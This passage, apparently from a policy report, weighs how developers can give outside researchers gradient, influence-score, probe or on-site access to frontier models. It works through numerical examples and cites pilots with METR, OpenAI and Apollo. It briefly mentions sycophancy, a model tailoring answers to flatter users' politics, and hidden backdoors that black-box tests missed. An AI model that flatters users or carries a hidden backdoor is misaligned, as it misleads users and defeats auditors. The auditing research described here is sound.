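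| Penalty on weight change | Server runs it: adds a named loss | Server runs it: user has no model to update | Impossible: needs weight gradients | Server runs it: returns test scores |
| Fisher information | Server runs it: returns totals | Possible: user squares and averages the gradients | Impossible: needs weight gradients | Totals possible; one value per weight impossible |

Returning weight gradients reveals the most about the model, yet users can carry out only two of the six methods with those gradients alone. The other four need an updated model, or information that weight gradients don't provide in a usable form. For example, a user searching for a better prompt needs both the gradient at a token's embedding and the embeddings of possible replacements. If the token appears once in the prompt and the model does not reuse its embedding matrix for its outputs, the token's row in that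 matrix's gradient contains the first. The weight gradients don't provide the replacements' embeddings in a usable form.

A service that offers only input gradients permits prompt search but prevents most other research. It would therefore be enough for testing robustness, but studying training would require a service that applies weight gradients on the server.

In the Fisher row, a summary can preserve part of the method. The average squares in the two-text example, 9 and 4, add up to 13, which is also the average squared length of the two gradients. A service that returns only gradient lengths can therefore provide the total, but not the separate values that the weight-change penalty needs.

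### Influence scores in full

An influence score estimates how a model's loss on a query would change if the developer had left one example out of training. Retraining the model without each example would take far too much compute, so the method uses gradients instead.

Suppose the developer trained the one-weight model, with w = 3, on 100 examples that all have x = 1 and whose targets average 3. The query from the start has x = 2 and a target of 10, so its loss is 8 and its gradient is −8. One training example has a target of 4, so its gradient is (3 − 4) × 1 = −1.

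The method also needs the curvature of the average training loss, H, which says how quickly the slope changes as the weight moves. Here it is 1. If g_q is the query's gradient and g_t is the training example's, removing one of n examples changes the query's loss by about

(1/n) · g_q · H⁻¹ · g_t = (1/100)(−8)(1)(−1) = 0.08

Retraining on the other 99 examples gives w = 296/99, or about 2.990. The query's loss rises from 8 to 8.081, so the estimate is close. The removed example had been lowering the query's loss, because its high target pulled the weight towards the value that fits the query.

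With more weights, the calculation uses long lists but still produces one number. The three-weight column below uses curvatures of 0.5, 2 and 1.

| Step | Three weights | Size for 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Query's gradient | (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) | 140 GB |
| Training example's gradient | (−0.3, 0.4, −0.5) | 140 GB |
| Divide the second gradient by the curvature | (−0.6, 0.2, −0.5) | 140 GB |
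| Multiply by the query's gradient and add up | −0.39 | 4 bytes |

Only the last number has to leave the server. It is negative, so removing this example would lower the query's loss.

Dividing by the curvature is simple here because each weight has its own curvature value. In general, H is a table with a row and a column for every weight, which for this model would contain 4.9 sextillion entries. Practical methods approximate H, often with the Fisher information. The server has to do this division too, because a plain dot product of the two gradients leaves out the curvature.

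These scores need the same safeguards as dot products. The service has to use output-only losses, accept only text from the user, and count its answers. Comparing 100 queries with 10,000 documents produces a million scores.

A service that trains the model without returning gradients can support a simpler version. The user trains for one step on the example with the target of 4, using a learning rate of 0.01. The weight moves to 3.01, and the query's loss falls from 8 to 7.9202. Dividing the fall by the learning rate gives 7.98, close to 8, the product of the two gradients. The result omits the curvature. The user also has to reset the model before testing the next example.

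None of the four designs supplies the training data. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* notes that research on how training data affects a model often requires the data and intermediate versions of the model as well as gradients. Outside researchers can submit their own documents, but if the model never saw a document, its score only estimates how adding it to the training data would change the model. To find which training examples shaped an answer, the developer would have to run the search over its own data.

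### Interpretability and new methods

A developer can run a method for researchers only if someone has already specified it. This works well for an auditor repeating a standard test on a new model, but poorly for exploratory research, where researchers often look at one result before deciding what to calculate next.

Interpretability research has the largest problem of this kind. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees said that "you'd need everything", including full access to the code, and that the work might one day be possible through an API but was not yet. Another thought researchers could map where a model processes information without seeing its activations or weights. A third objected that any such service would still reveal a lot about the model's architecture, such as the number and sizes of its parts.

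The engineering has improved since those 2023 interviews. NNsight supports much of this work through an API, but only on open models, so nobody yet knows whether such an API could also keep the weights secret.

Some interpretability questions do have short answers. Casper and colleagues discuss a test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users' views. An auditor trains a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's activations whether a user is conservative or liberal. If no probe can tell, the model probably can't adjust its answers to the user's politics. Bucknall and Trager point out that researchers don't need to see the activations to train a probe, so the server could train it and return only its accuracy.

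A low score would be weaker evidence if the researcher could try only one kind of probe, since another might succeed. Researchers would need to try several kinds and check that the service had trained each one properly. Each check uses up answers and developer time, which is a large part of the argument for working inside the company instead.

### Working on site

Casper's group propose secure research environments, in which auditors work with the full model on the developer's premises. They argue that this is more flexible than an API and reduces the risk that someone will copy or reconstruct the model. Auditors could write a loss with any penalty, look at full gradients and change their plans during the day, as long as they took none of the raw numbers away. The group's precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to nuclear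 facilities.

In March 2025 Tlaie and Farrell wrote that on-site evaluation was the preferred format but "currently unfeasible", because governments might see foreign inspectors as spies and no international body had the authority to send them. They suggested voluntary visits in the meantime, which have since begun.

*Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave researchers from METR, an independent evaluation group, employee-level access to its internal systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a secure on-site environment for outside assessors, including Goodfire, an interpretability company whose researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. Transluce, another assessor, describes its six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment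 Pilot with OpenAI*.

These arrangements can give assessors resources that no gradient interface offers. Under OpenAI's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, these may include model checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on the assessment. With training data, an assessor could in principle study the influence of real examples. Gradients and custom losses are not on the list, so assessors may have to negotiate for them.

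Developers have several reasons to refuse. Hurel and colleagues, who consulted frontier labs, write that developers restrict access because of security concerns such as leaks of intellectual property and theft by state-backed attackers. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several companies might unintentionally carry one company's know-how to another. Preparing and supervising visits also takes time from staff who may have little to spare. Bucknall and Trager write that even a model's size can be sensitive because it gives competitors a target.

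Some developers have also questioned whether deep access is useful. In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Black-box tests have missed hidden backdoors and other failures, which is evidence against the claim but does not show that every audit needs gradients.

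The security objections are stronger, but they also apply to employees. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be the greater risk, because AI companies regularly try to hire each other's researchers. They propose non-disclosure agreements and conflict-of-interest rules like those in financial auditing, but doubt that companies could enforce such rules as effectively on visitors as on staff without legal support.

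Bucknall and Trager suggest giving researchers access according to how much they are trusted. Many would get shallow access, a few would get more under confidentiality agreements, and a board independent of the company's own research could judge each project. Even the most trusted researchers would get only the access their project needed. A university group might then use input gradients remotely, while an interpretability team worked on site.

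The current pilots stop short of full trust. Mowshowitz and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) both say that OpenAI's programme falls short of its pledge. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports on a letter, backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for embedding evaluators in OpenAI and Anthropic.

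OpenAI may also ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind its conclusions, but it may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions, but outside readers still can't rerun the experiments. A remote service could let a second group repeat them on the same model if the developer kept old versions available, which the researchers in Bucknall and Trager's study also wanted.
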